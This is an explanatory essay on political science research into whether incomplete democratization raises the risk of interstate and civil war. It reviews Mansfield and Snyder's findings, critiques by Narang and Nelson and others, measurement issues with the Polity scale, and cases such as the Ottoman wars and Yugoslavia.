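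Each extra point of concentration lowers the total by 0.515, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The total reaches zero when *c* is 2.683 ÷ 0.515, or about 5.2. At that score, an incomplete transition does not change the risk of war. Above it, a state that has just left autocracy is less likely to go to war than a state that has not changed.

In this model, many incomplete transitions are not dangerous, because the effect disappears at a concentration score below the sample average of 5.6. The danger is limited to states well below that average, such as Chile before the War of the Pacific.

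The apparent benefit at high scores is somewhat doubtful. Mansfield and Snyder's theory gives a reason to think that strong institutions remove the danger, but no obvious reason to think that an incomplete transition makes a well-controlled state safer than it was before. The equation assumes that each point of concentration has the same effect on the logarithm of the odds. If the danger is large at 2 and gone by 5, a straight line will keep falling below zero at 6 and 7, even if the true effect levels off.

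The yearly risk adds up over the period in which a transition counts as recent. If Marovia's concentration score stayed at 2 from year 5 to year 9, a risk of 11.3% a year would give it about a 45% chance of entering at least one war in those five years. The chance would be about 20% with a score of 4, and about 11% without a transition. These rough estimates treat each year as independent, but they show why the finding attracted attention.

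Major powers start from a higher risk. The same coefficients give a major power about an 8% chance of entering a war in a year with no recent transition. After an incomplete transition, the chance is about 14% at a concentration of 4 and about 32% at a concentration of 2. But these figures rest on the assumption that a transition multiplies the odds by the same factor for major and minor powers. Mansfield and Snyder did not estimate a separate effect for major powers, and they probably had few cases from which to estimate one.

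### How firm are these numbers?

The two numbers in the formula are not very precise. Each is almost exactly twice its standard error, about the minimum researchers usually require for statistical significance. The effect of concentration could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about double the estimate. Mansfield and Snyder give no margin of error for the 11.3% figure itself.

The figure 2.683 is also easy to misread, because on its own it describes a transition in a state with a concentration score of zero. No state in the data changed its regime at that score, according to a note in the 2007 chapter, so both numbers are needed to describe the transitions in the data.

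Mansfield and Snyder measured regime change with the overall Polity score and also with three of its components separately, and having more than one measure helps their case. They think the components fit their theory better, because the cutoffs between categories correspond to real differences in how a country is run. The odds and vanishing points in this table again follow from their coefficients.

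| Measure of regime change | Odds of war after an incomplete transition at a concentration of 3, relative to no transition | Concentration at which the effect vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Polity score | 3.1 times | 5.2 |
| Competitiveness of political participation | 2.5 times | 4.6 |
| Openness of executive recruitment | 7.9 times | 4.9 |
| Constraints on the chief executive | 3.4 times | 6.1 |

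On every measure, incomplete transitions are more dangerous when concentration is low, and the effect disappears around the middle of the index. Mansfield and Snyder attach particular weight to the competitiveness of political participation, which gives the smallest effect of the four measures. It tracks whether a regime suppresses rival parties, tolerates them or lets them compete freely.

The largest effect, 7.9, comes from a measure of executive recruitment that has little to do with modern one-party states. It classes a country as autocratic if its ruler inherits absolute power or seizes power by force, and as mixed if a hereditary ruler shares authority with a minister. An incomplete transition therefore roughly means that an absolute monarch, or a ruler who took power by force, gives way to a monarch with a prime minister. Any regular process for choosing a leader counts as open, even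 without an election, so the Soviet Union after Stalin is classed as democratic and Victorian Britain as mixed. Mansfield and Snyder recognize these oddities and report similar results when they leave communist countries out, but the figure still applies more to the age of monarchies than to a country in which a party committee picks the leader.

They counted how many of the three components had changed and found that war became more likely with each additional change. For a state with a concentration of 3, they report that an incomplete transition on all three components was almost three times as likely to lead to war as a transition on just one. The count also gives much more precise estimates than the overall Polity score.

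They then compared each country only with itself at other times, because some countries may be prone to war for reasons of geography or history that the model does not include. This left 6,387 country-years, because the method can't use a country that never entered a war. At a concentration of 2, an incomplete transition still raised the odds of entering a war to 3.7 times their normal level. But the evidence that concentration matters became weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used the overall Polity score.

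They also worried that some democratizing states had joined the world wars or the Korean War only in name. Dropping the years of those wars made the effect slightly larger. The test still included the wars of the Ottoman break-up before 1914, and Narang and Nelson think the whole result depends on those wars.

Finally, they measured regime change over every interval from one to ten years, instead of only over five years. Incomplete transitions remained dangerous at low concentration, and the estimates were significant in all but a few cases. This is the best answer to the complaint about long windows, since the link between transitions and taking part in a war does not depend on them.

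The fullest version of the research is the book *Electing to Fight* (2005). In the charts that Mansfield and Snyder adapted from it for their 2007 chapter, incomplete democratization under weak institutions again carries the greatest risk on all four measures. But because the charts cover the same years, 1816 to 1992, and use the same kind of regime data, they are more a restatement of the 2002 result than a new test of it.

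### Complete transitions and moves toward autocracy

For countries that reach full democracy, the predicted risk in the first table ranges from 3.2% down to 1.8%. These figures are close to the 2.4% for unchanged states, and the estimates behind them are imprecise, so the results based on the overall Polity score give no reason to think complete transitions affect the risk of war. No state in the sample went to war after completing a transition on all three component measures.

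For two of the components, executive recruitment and executive constraints, complete transitions became more dangerous as domestic concentration rose, the opposite of what Mansfield and Snyder expected. The pattern lost its statistical significance when they compared each country only with itself, and they suspect that it reflects lasting differences between countries. They may be right, but the claim about strong institutions still has support only for incomplete transitions, and the study does not show that a more centralized state is always safer to democratize.

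The study's evidence that the direction of change matters is also weaker than its summary suggests. Mansfield and Snyder conclude that moves toward democracy are more dangerous than moves toward autocracy. But on the overall Polity score, the predicted risk at a concentration of 4 was 4.4% for an autocracy that moved up into the mixed category and 3.2% for a democracy that slid back into it. At a concentration of 5, the figures were 2.7% and 2.1%. As concentration rose, both risks fell at almost the same rate.

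Two facts favor their reading. No backsliding state with a concentration below 4 went to war, so this group has no equivalent of the 11.3% at the top of the table. Moves toward autocracy also had no significant effect under any of the component measures. With so few wars of this kind, though, the data cannot rule out that moving into the middle of the scale is risky from either direction.

### Starting wars, minor disputes and pairs of states

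These results all concern taking part in wars, and the evidence on starting them is weaker. Incomplete transitions were significantly linked to starting interstate wars only when Mansfield and Snyder measured regime change over seven to ten years. At those intervals, the odds of starting a war rose by 59% to 77% for each of the three components that had changed. At five years, the estimated increase was about 40%, but the margin of error included no effect.

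The claim that half-democratized states start wars, and don't merely get caught up in them, relies on the longer periods, so it faces the same objection as the 1995 study. Mansfield and Snyder chose five-year periods partly because nobody could reasonably say that events at the beginning were irrelevant by the end. A critic who thought ten years was too long in 1995 has no reason to accept ten years here.

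Complete transitions had a large short-term effect. Each component that had changed multiplied the odds of starting a war by 3.5 when measured over one year and by 2.2 when measured over two.

Among states that fought interstate wars, however, those with a very recent complete transition were also significantly more likely to have been the target. Both results can be true if very new democracies enter more wars of every kind. But the second result is hard to reconcile with Mansfield and Snyder's conclusion that no evidence shows democratizing states to be especially prone to being attacked. That conclusion holds only for incomplete transitions.

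In *Incomplete Democratic Transitions and the Outbreak of Military Disputes* (2002), Mansfield and Snyder moved from studying wars to studying militarized disputes, a broader category. They found that incomplete transitions significantly increased a state's involvement in such disputes, while complete transitions added little risk. They treat this as support for their theory but not as a substitute for evidence about war, because even mature democracies have had disputes with each other that stopped well short of war.

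Mansfield and Snyder also examined pairs of states, both in that article and in later work. A study of single states can show that a democratizing country is more likely to fight, but it reveals little about which countries it fights, and a country may look warlike only because it has dangerous neighbors. Studying pairs lets researchers account for both governments and for the other factors that matter in research on the democratic peace. Mansfield and Snyder report that incomplete transitions were still dangerous after they accounted for these. For disputes, at least, the result seems to depend on definitions, as Baliga and colleagues found when they redefined the middle of the Polity scale.

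## Does the finding hold up when others re-examine it?

Mansfield and Snyder's estimates of the danger depend on country-years that combined a recent incomplete transition, weak institutions and a new external war. Narang and Nelson found only six such country-years in the data. They calculated that there would have been 6.5 if wars had occurred at random across country-years, regardless of regime change or institutions.

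The total can be no higher than chance even though the yearly risk in the table climbs to 11.3%, because the total combines all the weak states, whereas the regression estimates how the risk changes with the concentration score. If most of the six wars involved the very weakest states, the regression would show a high risk at the bottom of the index even with a total no higher than chance. The regression also adjusts for major powers fighting more than other states, but this makes less difference. If major powers accounted for a tenth of all country-years, removing their extra wars would lower the number of wars expected by chance from 6.5 to a little over 5.

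Still, six wars are very few for estimating how the risk changes with institutional strength, so the estimate depends heavily on which six they were.

### The Ottoman wars

In four of the six wars, the state that had recently left autocracy was the Ottoman Empire, which was under attack by others. Only Chile, in 1879, started its war. Narang and Nelson read Mansfield and Snyder as claiming that weak, half-democratized states start wars, and one case is very little support for that.

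The record is lopsided, but less so than it looks. If each state in a war had an even chance of having started it, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that five or more of the six had not started theirs. The four Ottoman wars also had causes in common, so they are weaker evidence than four wars fought by four different countries would be.

Three of the four came in quick succession. In 1908 the Young Turks, a movement of army officers and exiled reformers, forced the sultan to restore the constitution and parliament. Italy invaded Ottoman Libya in 1911. The next year, before that war was over, Bulgaria, Greece, Serbia and Montenegro attacked the empire's remaining provinces in Europe. In 1913 the victors fought each other over the territory they had taken, and Ottoman troops retook the city of Edirne from Bulgaria, so "under attack" doesn't fit the Ottoman role in that last war well.

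Narang and Nelson found that the statistical link between incomplete transitions and war disappears if the wars of 1911 to 1913 are counted as one. An invented example shows how recounting a few wars can have this effect. Suppose that very weak states fresh out of autocracy account for 50 country-years and are no more war-prone than other states, with a 2.4% chance of entering a war each year. We would expect about 1.2 wars. Four or more would occur by chance only 3% of the time, so a researcher who found four would probably report a significant result. But if three of those four wars were counted as one, the total would fall to two. Two or more would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the result would no longer be significant.

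Whether to merge the three wars is a matter of judgment. The opponents were different, and each decided separately to fight. But the Balkan states attacked when they did partly because Italy had tied down and exposed the Ottoman army, and the 1913 war was fought over territory won in 1912. A statistical model that treats the wars as separate tests of the theory can count the Ottoman constitution of 1908 three times as evidence that democratization leads to war, even though one chain of events explains most of what followed.

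It is also doubtful that the constitution was the main cause. The empire had been losing wars and territory for more than a century, mostly under sultans who ruled without a parliament. In one of their tests, Mansfield and Snyder compared each country with itself at other times. This controls for a country's permanent features, but not for a long decline that happened to reach its worst point a few years after a reform.

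Mansfield and Snyder's mechanism appears late in the story. In January 1913 the Young Turks' party overthrew the government, which it accused of being ready to give up Edirne, and the war with the Balkan states soon resumed. This was a clear case of nationalist outbidding, but it prolonged a war that the empire's neighbors had started, and it helped to end the constitutional experiment. The neighbors' attacks fit better with the simpler idea that states in disarray get attacked by their neighbors.

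### No wars in 63 country-years

Narang and Nelson report 63 country-years since 1945 in which a state with weak institutions had recently made an incomplete transition, and no war began in any of them.

How surprising that is depends on how many wars we should have expected. The table uses the yearly risks of war that Mansfield and Snyder predicted for states at different levels of domestic concentration, and treats the 63 country-years as independent.

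| Assumed yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | Expected wars in 63 country-years | Chance of no wars at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | No recent change of regime | 1.5 | 22% |
| 2.7% | Incomplete transition, concentration of 5 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 4.4% | Incomplete transition, concentration of 4 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 7.1% | Incomplete transition, concentration of 3 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 11.3% | Incomplete transition, concentration of 2 | 7.1 | Less than 0.1% |

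If the true risk of war was 4.4% a year, all 63 country-years would be peaceful about 6% of the time (0.956^63 ≈ 0.06). If incomplete transitions made no difference, this would happen about 22% of the time. The peaceful record is nearly four times as likely if incomplete transitions pose no special danger. This is some evidence for Narang and Nelson's view, but a reader who was already confident in Mansfield and Snyder's view could reasonably still favor it.

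This is only a rough check. The same state can appear in the data for five years running, so 63 country-years may come from as few as 13 transitions. A country that is safe one year because of its geography or alliances is probably safe the next, so long peaceful runs are more common than the table implies. The 4.4% figure is also based on roughly the average distribution of strength among the major powers since 1816. Strength was much less evenly distributed just after the Second World War, and Mansfield and Snyder's own model predicts fewer wars under such conditions. The figure also has a wide margin of error.

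These corrections all make the absence of wars less surprising, but the highest estimates still don't fit it. A risk of 11.3% would have produced about seven wars among very weak states if most of the 63 belonged to that group. The estimates for such states come from before 1945, and either they were too high or something later lowered the risk.

Narang and Nelson also found that leaving out the regime-change variables makes the model no worse at telling the years in which states entered wars from the years in which they did not. This is a fair objection to the view that democratization explains much of the world's warfare, but a weaker one to the claim that a particular kind of state is in danger. At a risk of 2% or 3% a year, Mansfield and Snyder's 9,229 country-years would include something like 200 to 300 entries into war, and the six in question are about 2% or 3% of those. Even a large,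 real effect on so few cases would hardly change how well the model predicts the rest.

### The best-known cases are not among the six

Narang and Nelson also object to Mansfield and Snyder's choice of case studies. If no war began in any of the 63 country-years since 1945 in which a weak state had a recent incomplete transition, then Iran in 1980 and Argentina in 1982, two of the theory's best-known examples, cannot have fit that description when their wars broke out. Nor can Turkey in 1974, whose transition was in any case complete. Germany in 1914 doesn't fit because its change of regime was decades old.

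Argentina is an example in the book but is missing from the count. Its newly legal parties and freer press were changes in political participation. The overall Polity score also depends on how a country chooses its ruler and what limits that ruler faces, and in both respects Argentina was still a military dictatorship. Whether a coder records a transition therefore depends on whether they look at the parties or the junta.

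How Argentina is classified affects which theory the Falklands War supports. If Argentina was democratizing, the war is an example of old elites using nationalism to manage a political opening. If it was still an autocracy, the war looks like a gamble by unpopular generals who feared losing power, which could happen in a dictatorship that had no plans to reform. The generals' motives would be much the same in either case, but their behavior would be evidence about democratization only in the first.

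Counting Germany would mean giving up the five-year window. Mansfield and Snyder's account of German politics may well be right, but a rule that included Germany would also have to include every other state that had been a mixed regime for forty years, and many of those stayed at peace. Until someone adds those states, we cannot judge from the German case whether the danger of war is greater than usual.

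### Mansfield and Snyder's reply

Mansfield and Snyder replied in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*. They stood by their claim, but said it covers civil as well as external war, because elites may "play the nationalist card" against rivals at home as well as abroad. A count of external wars therefore cannot settle the question by itself. A state that began to democratize and then fell into civil war would support the theory, though Narang and Nelson would count it as a failure.

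Mansfield and Snyder also describe the dangerous states as those without the institutional capacity to sustain democratic politics. This description is closer to their theory than the index of domestic concentration is, because an orderly police state may score well on the index. So Narang and Nelson could be entirely right about the index and still leave the broader claim untested. But the statistical support for the theory also comes from the index, so a defender who rejects the index as a poor measure has to give up that support too.

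Their published research bears on the dispute over the length of the time window, the coding of cases and the evidence from pairs of states.

Mansfield and Snyder's 2002 study had already found the link between incomplete transitions and war in nearly every time window from one to ten years. The Ottoman constitution was restored in 1908, so every window of five years or more includes all three wars that began between 1911 and 1913. The agreement among those windows is less reassuring because it rests largely on the same wars. Windows of one or two years exclude them, so the results for those windows are a better answer to Narang and Nelson.

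Longer windows would also bring in new cases, some of which would support the finding. Serbian officers killed their autocratic king in 1903, parliamentary politics followed, and Serbia attacked the Ottoman Empire nine years later. A ten-year window would count Serbia as recently opened, so the war of 1912 would have a recently opened state on the attacking side as well as the defending side. The old objection to long windows would still apply.

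Mansfield and Snyder's best defense of their coding is that they measured regime change in four ways and found the same pattern each time. Argentina belongs in the category on the measure of political participation, which they think fits the theory best, so the complaint about Argentina is much weaker on that measure. But all four measures were applied to the same list of wars. If the same few wars produce all of the results, those results are not four independent pieces of evidence. The most helpful test would be to repeat each analysis with the Ottoman wars merged and see which results remain.

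The evidence on war from pairs of states has a similar problem, because a study of pairs can count one large war several times. Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia all fought the Ottoman Empire in 1912, which can count as three wars, so studying pairs could increase the influence of the Ottoman case. Evidence about militarized disputes is more robust, because there have been far more disputes than wars and no single empire dominates the record. But it supports a more limited claim, since most disputes never become wars.

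### Smooth transitions and rocky ones

Long before Narang and Nelson, Andrew Enterline (1996) and William Thompson and Richard Tucker (1997) criticized how Mansfield and Snyder had specified their original model. They were disputing the broad claim of 1995, not the narrower one of 2002. People still confuse the two claims. Bogaards (2023), in *Refreshing Our Memory of a Classic*, points to a 2021 encyclopedia entry on democratic transitions that reviews the debate over the 1995 article but leaves out the later book and cites nothing published after 2005.

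In *Democratizing for Peace*, Ward and Gleditsch (1998) challenged the broad claim most directly. Using the same sources as Mansfield and Snyder, the Polity data and the Correlates of War list, they found that states cut their chance of being in a war by about half as they become more democratic. They also found that rocky or especially rapid transitions raised the risk of war, as did reversals.

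Marovia's history shows how such a result can coexist with Mansfield and Snyder's. By Ward and Gleditsch's estimates, a state that climbed steadily from -8 to +9 over thirty years would become safer. Marovia instead jumped nine points in year 4, reached +9 in year 12 and fell back to +5 in year 20. Democracy would have made it safer, but the sudden jumps and the relapse would have made it more dangerous, so the net effect depends on the relative sizes of these effects. Mansfield and Snyder ask only about the years just after Marovia enters the middle of the scale.

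Mansfield and Snyder still disagree with Ward and Gleditsch about how the speed of a transition affects the risk of war. Mansfield and Snyder consider a quick transition to full democracy much less dangerous than one that stops halfway, whereas Ward and Gleditsch associate especially rapid change with war. Some of Mansfield and Snyder's own evidence supports Ward and Gleditsch, since complete transitions were strongly linked to starting wars within the first year or two. The research therefore does not establish that moving through the middle of the scale as fast as possible is the safest course.

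A halving of the risk is also surprising in itself. If democracies differ from other states mainly in not fighting each other, democratizing should make a state half as likely to fight only if many of its likely opponents are democracies too. Ward and Gleditsch say their finding is about contemporary states, which have had more democratic neighbors than nineteenth-century states did, and that may explain some of the difference.

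In their next study, *War and Peace in Space and Time* (2000), Gleditsch and Ward extended the analysis to cover 1875 to 1996 and built a new database of which countries border each other. Wars cluster in certain regions and periods, and a model that ignores this may attribute a war to a country's regime when its location mattered more. They used a general additive model, which estimates the shape of each relationship from the data instead of assuming a straight line. Democratization again lowered the risk of war, while large swings back and forth between democracy and autocracy could raise it. A history of peace reduced the risk, and a region full of conflict greatly increased it.

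This last result suggests another way to read the Ottoman wars. The empire reformed in what was then the most dangerous part of Europe, next to several young states that all claimed its territory. The same constitution in a quiet region might not have led to war. Mansfield and Snyder's main model includes the distribution of power among the world's strongest states but not whether a country's own region is at war, so it cannot separate the effect of the Ottoman reforms from the effect of being in the Balkans.

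These studies undermine any simple warning that democratization leads to war. They do not rule out a danger confined to weak states, because democratizing countries could easily be peaceful on average while a small group of them was at high risk.

### Seven measures of regime change

Cutoffs and coding rules cause problems beyond the Argentine case. *Democratization in Conflict Research* (Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer, 2017) compares seven measures of regime change, based on three different ideas of what democracy is. The underlying measures of democracy agree closely about which countries are democratic, but much less about which have recently become more democratic.

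Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that two indexes both track a country's true level of democracy, each with random errors of its own. True levels vary a great deal from one country to another, with a standard deviation of, say, 7 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation between the two indexes is then

7² ÷ (7² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.96

Now use the same indexes to measure change over five years. Most countries change little in that time, so the true changes might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. Each measured change also contains two errors, one from the score at the start and one from the score at the end. The correlation between the indexes falls to

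2² ÷ (2² + 2 × 1.5²) ≈ 0.47

With these invented numbers, the two indexes are nearly interchangeable as measures of democracy, but they share less than a quarter of their variation when used to measure democratization (0.47 squared is about 0.22). Researchers who choose different indexes are therefore, in effect, studying different lists of countries.

Bernhard and colleagues then estimated the effect of each measure on several kinds of conflict. The results varied widely. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratization in Conflict Studies*, reports "no consistent support that democratization affects conflict". Pairs of democracies were less likely to come into conflict under every measure. More surprisingly, moves toward autocracy had a more robust link to conflict than researchers had recognized.

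Mansfield and Snyder could be right despite the inconsistent results, because poor measurement tends to hide real effects. But moves toward autocracy were measured with the same indexes and the same errors, and their link to conflict still appeared. Measurement error may have hidden an effect of democratization, but that effect would have to be weaker or rarer than the effect of moves toward autocracy.

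That is nearly the opposite of what Mansfield and Snyder predicted, since they expected no added danger from states that slide back. Ward and Gleditsch had found a danger in reversals two decades earlier. The concern is even older. Bogaards observes that the 1996 exchange that followed Mansfield and Snyder's first article was as much about moves toward autocracy as about moves toward democracy. Some of the association may arise because governments that are at war, or expect to be, often jail critics and postpone elections. Without good evidence on timing, it would be rash to conclude either that backsliding causes wars or that it is harmless.

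### Territorial disputes and Armenia

More recent work has mostly gone against the theory. Bogaards cites Liu, who in 2017 complained of "excessive pessimism" about democratization's effect on peace. He also cites Denison and Wiegand, who in 2021 studied how states handle territorial claims and found no significant link between incomplete democratization and the use of military means.

We should most expect to find such a link in disputes over territory. Land that a nation regards as its own lends itself to outbidding, and the wars over the Atacama, Cyprus and the Falklands were all about territory. Denison and Wiegand explain the absence of a link by arguing that leaders of new democracies have strong incentives to find peaceful solutions. They could be thinking of the same insecure politicians as Mansfield and Snyder but drawing the opposite conclusion about what those politicians will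 do. A new leader may want a quick victory to impress the nationalists, or may want the border settled so that the army has less reason to interfere in politics. The stronger motive probably varies from country to country, and if the two often cancelled out, the average effect would be near zero.

The strongest recent case for Mansfield and Snyder's finding is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed. Mass protests had brought a new democratic government to power in Armenia in 2018. In a 2023 study that Bogaards summarizes, Babayev and Mahmudov argue that this government turned increasingly to nationalism in its struggle with the old elites. They also argue that its provocations "outraged" people in Azerbaijan, a word Bogaards notes they use fifteen times, and that Azerbaijan then attacked.

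If the account is right, it is a modern example of a possibility Mansfield and Snyder allow for, that nationalist politics in a democratizing state leads a neighbor to strike first. It would also mean that counting who started a war can miss wars that democratization helped cause, as Narang and Nelson's tally of attackers and targets might. But Azerbaijan had its own reasons to attack. It had lost the territory in the 1990s and had since grown richer and better armed, and serious fighting had broken out in 2016, two years before the Armenian protests. Showing that democratization mattered would require evidence that Azerbaijan would have waited if the old Armenian leaders had still been in office.

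Armenia also fits the statistical finding poorly. It held multiparty elections before 2018, though flawed ones, so it moved from a partly open regime to a more democratic one. In Mansfield and Snyder's data, the increased risk of war is mainly for states that have just left autocracy and gone no further.

### What survives

The claim that democratization in general leads to external war has little support left, and Mansfield and Snyder no longer make it. Their narrower claim is uncertain, and support for it varies with the outcome, measure and period studied.

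| Claim | Measure and period | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Weak states that have recently left autocracy are more likely to be in an external war | Polity score and its components, 1816–1992 | Mansfield and Snyder find a large effect; on Narang and Nelson's count, it depends on the Ottoman wars before 1914 |
| The same claim for recent times | Incomplete transitions in weak states since 1945 | No wars in 63 country-years, which counts against a large effect but not a small one |
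| These states start wars | Same data, 1816–1992 | One clear case, Chile in 1879; significant statistical results only with windows of seven to ten years |
| Incomplete transitions lead to more militarized disputes | Polity score, mostly before 1945 in Baliga and colleagues' data | Depends on where researchers draw the line between regimes; Denison and Wiegand find no link for territorial disputes |
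| Reversals and large swings raise the risk of war | Polity score, 1875–1996, and other measures of regime change | Several studies agree, though war may also cause some of the reversals |

The danger in its strongest form therefore applies to countries that have just loosened autocratic rule, have a weak central government and have neighbors that want their land. The Ottoman Empire met all three conditions. We cannot tell from its history alone whether it fought so many wars because it had opened up or because it was weak and surrounded, and too few similar countries have gone to war since to settle the question.

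## Does democratization bring civil war and ethnic conflict?

The competition that Mansfield and Snyder describe can end in civil war because nationalist politicians don't need a foreign enemy. Anyone who wants to lead "the nation" has to decide who belongs to it, and in a country with several ethnic groups, the people left out may live inside its borders.

A weak state may be more likely to break apart than to attack a neighbor. To attack, a government needs money and an army that follows orders. A civil war can start because the government has neither, especially if the police already answer to regional bosses. A new government also has trouble making believable promises. It may sincerely offer a minority fair treatment, but it can't guarantee that the next government will honor the offer. The minority may prefer to fight now, while the state is weak, rather than trust a state that is growing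 stronger.

Weakness can make one kind of war more likely and the other less likely, so civil war and external war each need their own evidence. Counting both also makes it easier to confirm the theory by chance. Suppose an ordinary state has a 2% chance of falling into civil war each year. In the 63 country-years in which Narang and Nelson found no external war, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one civil war even if reform made no difference. One or two civil wars in those years would therefore be weak evidence for the theory.

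### Being in the middle or just arriving there

By the late 1990s, researchers had found that civil wars were more common in mixed regimes than in either autocracies or democracies. They had also found that civil wars were more common in states whose regimes had recently changed, whether toward democracy or autocracy. These could have been the same finding, since many mixed regimes are the product of a recent change. Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001) tried to separate the two patterns in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, using data from 1816 to 1992, the same years that Mansfield and Snyder studied. Their statistical model included both a country's place on the Polity scale and the time since its last regime change.

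The table uses invented yearly risks of civil war for Marovia to show what the researchers were looking for. It covers three cases, in which the risk doubles if a country is between autocracy and democracy, if it has changed recently, or for each of these reasons.

| Marovia's condition | Only the middle matters | Only change matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing autocracy (year 3) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
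| New mixed regime (year 5) | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Settled mixed regime (year 10) | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| New democracy (year 13) | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Year 10 can settle the question but year 5 can't, because year 5 is dangerous in every column. Hegre and colleagues found that mixed regimes were the most prone to civil war even after they had had time to settle following a change. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* reports that mixed regimes are most likely to have a civil war in their first years. The two results are compatible if being a mixed regime and having changed recently both raise the risk, as in the last column.

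This differs from the evidence on external war, where Mansfield and Snyder found no significant extra danger in settled mixed regimes. The usual explanation is that a mixed regime gives its opponents room to organize but little hope of winning power peacefully. An autocracy would jail them, and a democracy would let them run for office. On this account, the danger lasts as long as the regime stays mixed, whether or not its leaders turn to nationalism.

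Hegre and colleagues still concluded that a country that starts to democratize will most probably end up as a durable democracy, because mixed regimes tend not to last and democracies last longer than autocracies. But it may take several attempts. Most of the openings that Maerz and colleagues counted failed to produce a democracy.

### What if the score already records the fighting?

A country can land in the middle of the Polity scale because its people are already fighting each other. Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, pointed out that some components of the scale include a "factional" category for countries where political competition is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent". The Polity codebook lists civil war as a possible sign of extreme factionalism. The scale may therefore partly measure the civil war that researchers use it to predict.

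The scoring rules show how this can happen. If politics becomes factional, an autocracy loses the 4 autocracy points it got for repressing all opposition, and a democracy loses the 3 democracy points it got for settled party competition. Coders normally give either country 1 democracy point and 1 autocracy point instead, which cancel out. An autocracy at -8 would therefore rise to -4, and a democracy at +9 would fall to +6. Both would count as mixed regimes under Mansfield and Snyder's cutoffs, though neither had changed how it chose its leader or the limits on that leader. The most widely used version of the scale also gives a score of 0 to a country whose central government has collapsed completely.

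When Vreeland removed the components that include the factional category and repeated the earlier analysis, the link between mixed regimes and civil war disappeared. His trimmed scale still measures how a country chooses its chief executive and how far other institutions can restrain that person, and countries in the middle on those measures had no clear extra risk. The remaining link was between political violence and civil war, which is much less surprising.

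A defender of the theory could reply that factional politics, in which rival groups already treat elections as a fight for survival, may be how reform leads to war, so removing it from the data removes the mechanism. This is reasonable, but it changes the warning to one about countries with violent factions, which an observer could recognize without knowing whether they were democratizing.

Vreeland's objection is also a particular problem for Mansfield and Snyder, because he removed the component they favor, the competitiveness of political participation. Their results on external war are less vulnerable, because the definition of factionalism doesn't mention fighting abroad. Anyone who extends their theory to civil war with the same measure needs to show that the violence came after the change in score.

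Civil war can also cause moves toward autocracy. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, studied conflicts since 1948 and concluded that the start of a conflict causes a large fall in democracy, which continues for nearly a decade. The fall appears in civil wars but not in wars between states, and is concentrated in highly divided societies and in wars that the government wins. Governments at war censored the press, purged judges and suspended constitutions. Some of the association between moves toward autocracy and civil war must therefore come from reverse causation.

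This can't easily explain a link between *democratization* and civil war, since war usually pushes a country away from democracy. But there are exceptions. In Sierra Leone in the 1990s, the military government's failure to defeat a rebellion helped cause the unrest that forced it to call elections.

### Periods of reform and periods of repression

Cederman, Hug and Krebs (2010), in *Democratization and Civil War*, tried to measure change more accurately. Suppose the score of Marovia's neighbor rises two points a year for six years. A five-year comparison like Mansfield and Snyder's records the rise late, may miss when it started, and still shows a change after the rise has ended. Cederman, Hug and Krebs wrote an algorithm that searches each country's scores for sustained movement in one direction, to test whether civil wars followed the *start* of a period of democratization.

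They found that the start of a period of democratization was strongly linked to the outbreak of civil war, and the link held across several lists of civil wars. It also held when they accounted for the country's type of regime at the time, so being in the middle of the scale between autocracy and democracy does not explain it. The start of a move toward autocracy also raised the risk, and much more suddenly.

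The difference in timing makes sense, because a ruler who cancels an election or bans a party gives opponents an immediate reason to resist, while politicians in a country that is opening up need time to build followings, frighten them and arm them. But the result for moves toward autocracy also weakens the claim that democratization is especially dangerous, since upheaval in either direction seems to raise the risk of civil war.

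Cederman, Hug and Krebs also found that democratization had an effect only on conflicts over who controls the government, not on conflicts over territory, in which a region fights for autonomy or independence. This is unexpected for a theory about nationalism, since people usually picture ethnic conflict as a region trying to leave. The researchers said that ethnic civil wars needed further study.

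### Elections, sore losers and ethnic groups

Two of the same researchers took up that question in a later study, *Elections and Ethnic Civil War* (Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug, 2012). It looked at elections because they have dates and the theory gives clear reasons why violence might follow them. Politicians may win votes by attacking other groups, and the losers may refuse to accept the result. In Ivory Coast in 2010, official results gave President Laurent Gbagbo's challenger a narrow lead, but the Constitutional Council then threw out votes that came mostly from the Muslim north. Gbagbo held on to power, and fighting followed.

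"Elections and Ethnic Civil War" found that ethnic civil wars were more likely after competitive elections, especially after the first and second elections following a period without elections. The second election may be dangerous because it shows whether the winners of the first will give up power.

Among individual ethnic groups, the pattern depended on what a group could hope to win. A small group can't expect to capture the capital, so it is more likely to fight for autonomy or secession, and small groups were more likely to start such conflicts after competitive elections. Large groups were more likely to fight for control of the central government, especially after uncompetitive elections, and genuine competition strongly reduced that risk. A fair vote may therefore make a large excluded group less likely to rebel but a small one in the same country more likely to.

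Researchers disagree about whether elections cause civil war and ethnic conflict. Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug cite Birnir, who found that first democratic elections tend to stabilize ethnic politics, and Cheibub and Hays, who argue that governments sometimes call elections because they expect violence. If so, some elections would come before wars without causing them.

### Yugoslavia and Bulgaria

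Yugoslavia is the standard example of nationalist competition destroying a state. It was a communist federation of six republics, and by the late 1980s it had heavy debts, high inflation and a weak central government. Each republic had its own party leadership, police and television stations.

In 1987, Slobodan Milošević, the leader of Serbia's communist party, took up the grievances of Serbs in Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province. He used the issue to defeat his party rivals, and in 1989 Serbia took away most of Kosovo's autonomy. This frightened the leaders of Slovenia and Croatia, whose voters saw what Serbia might do with more power over the federation. Yugoslavia's federal communist party fell apart in January 1990.

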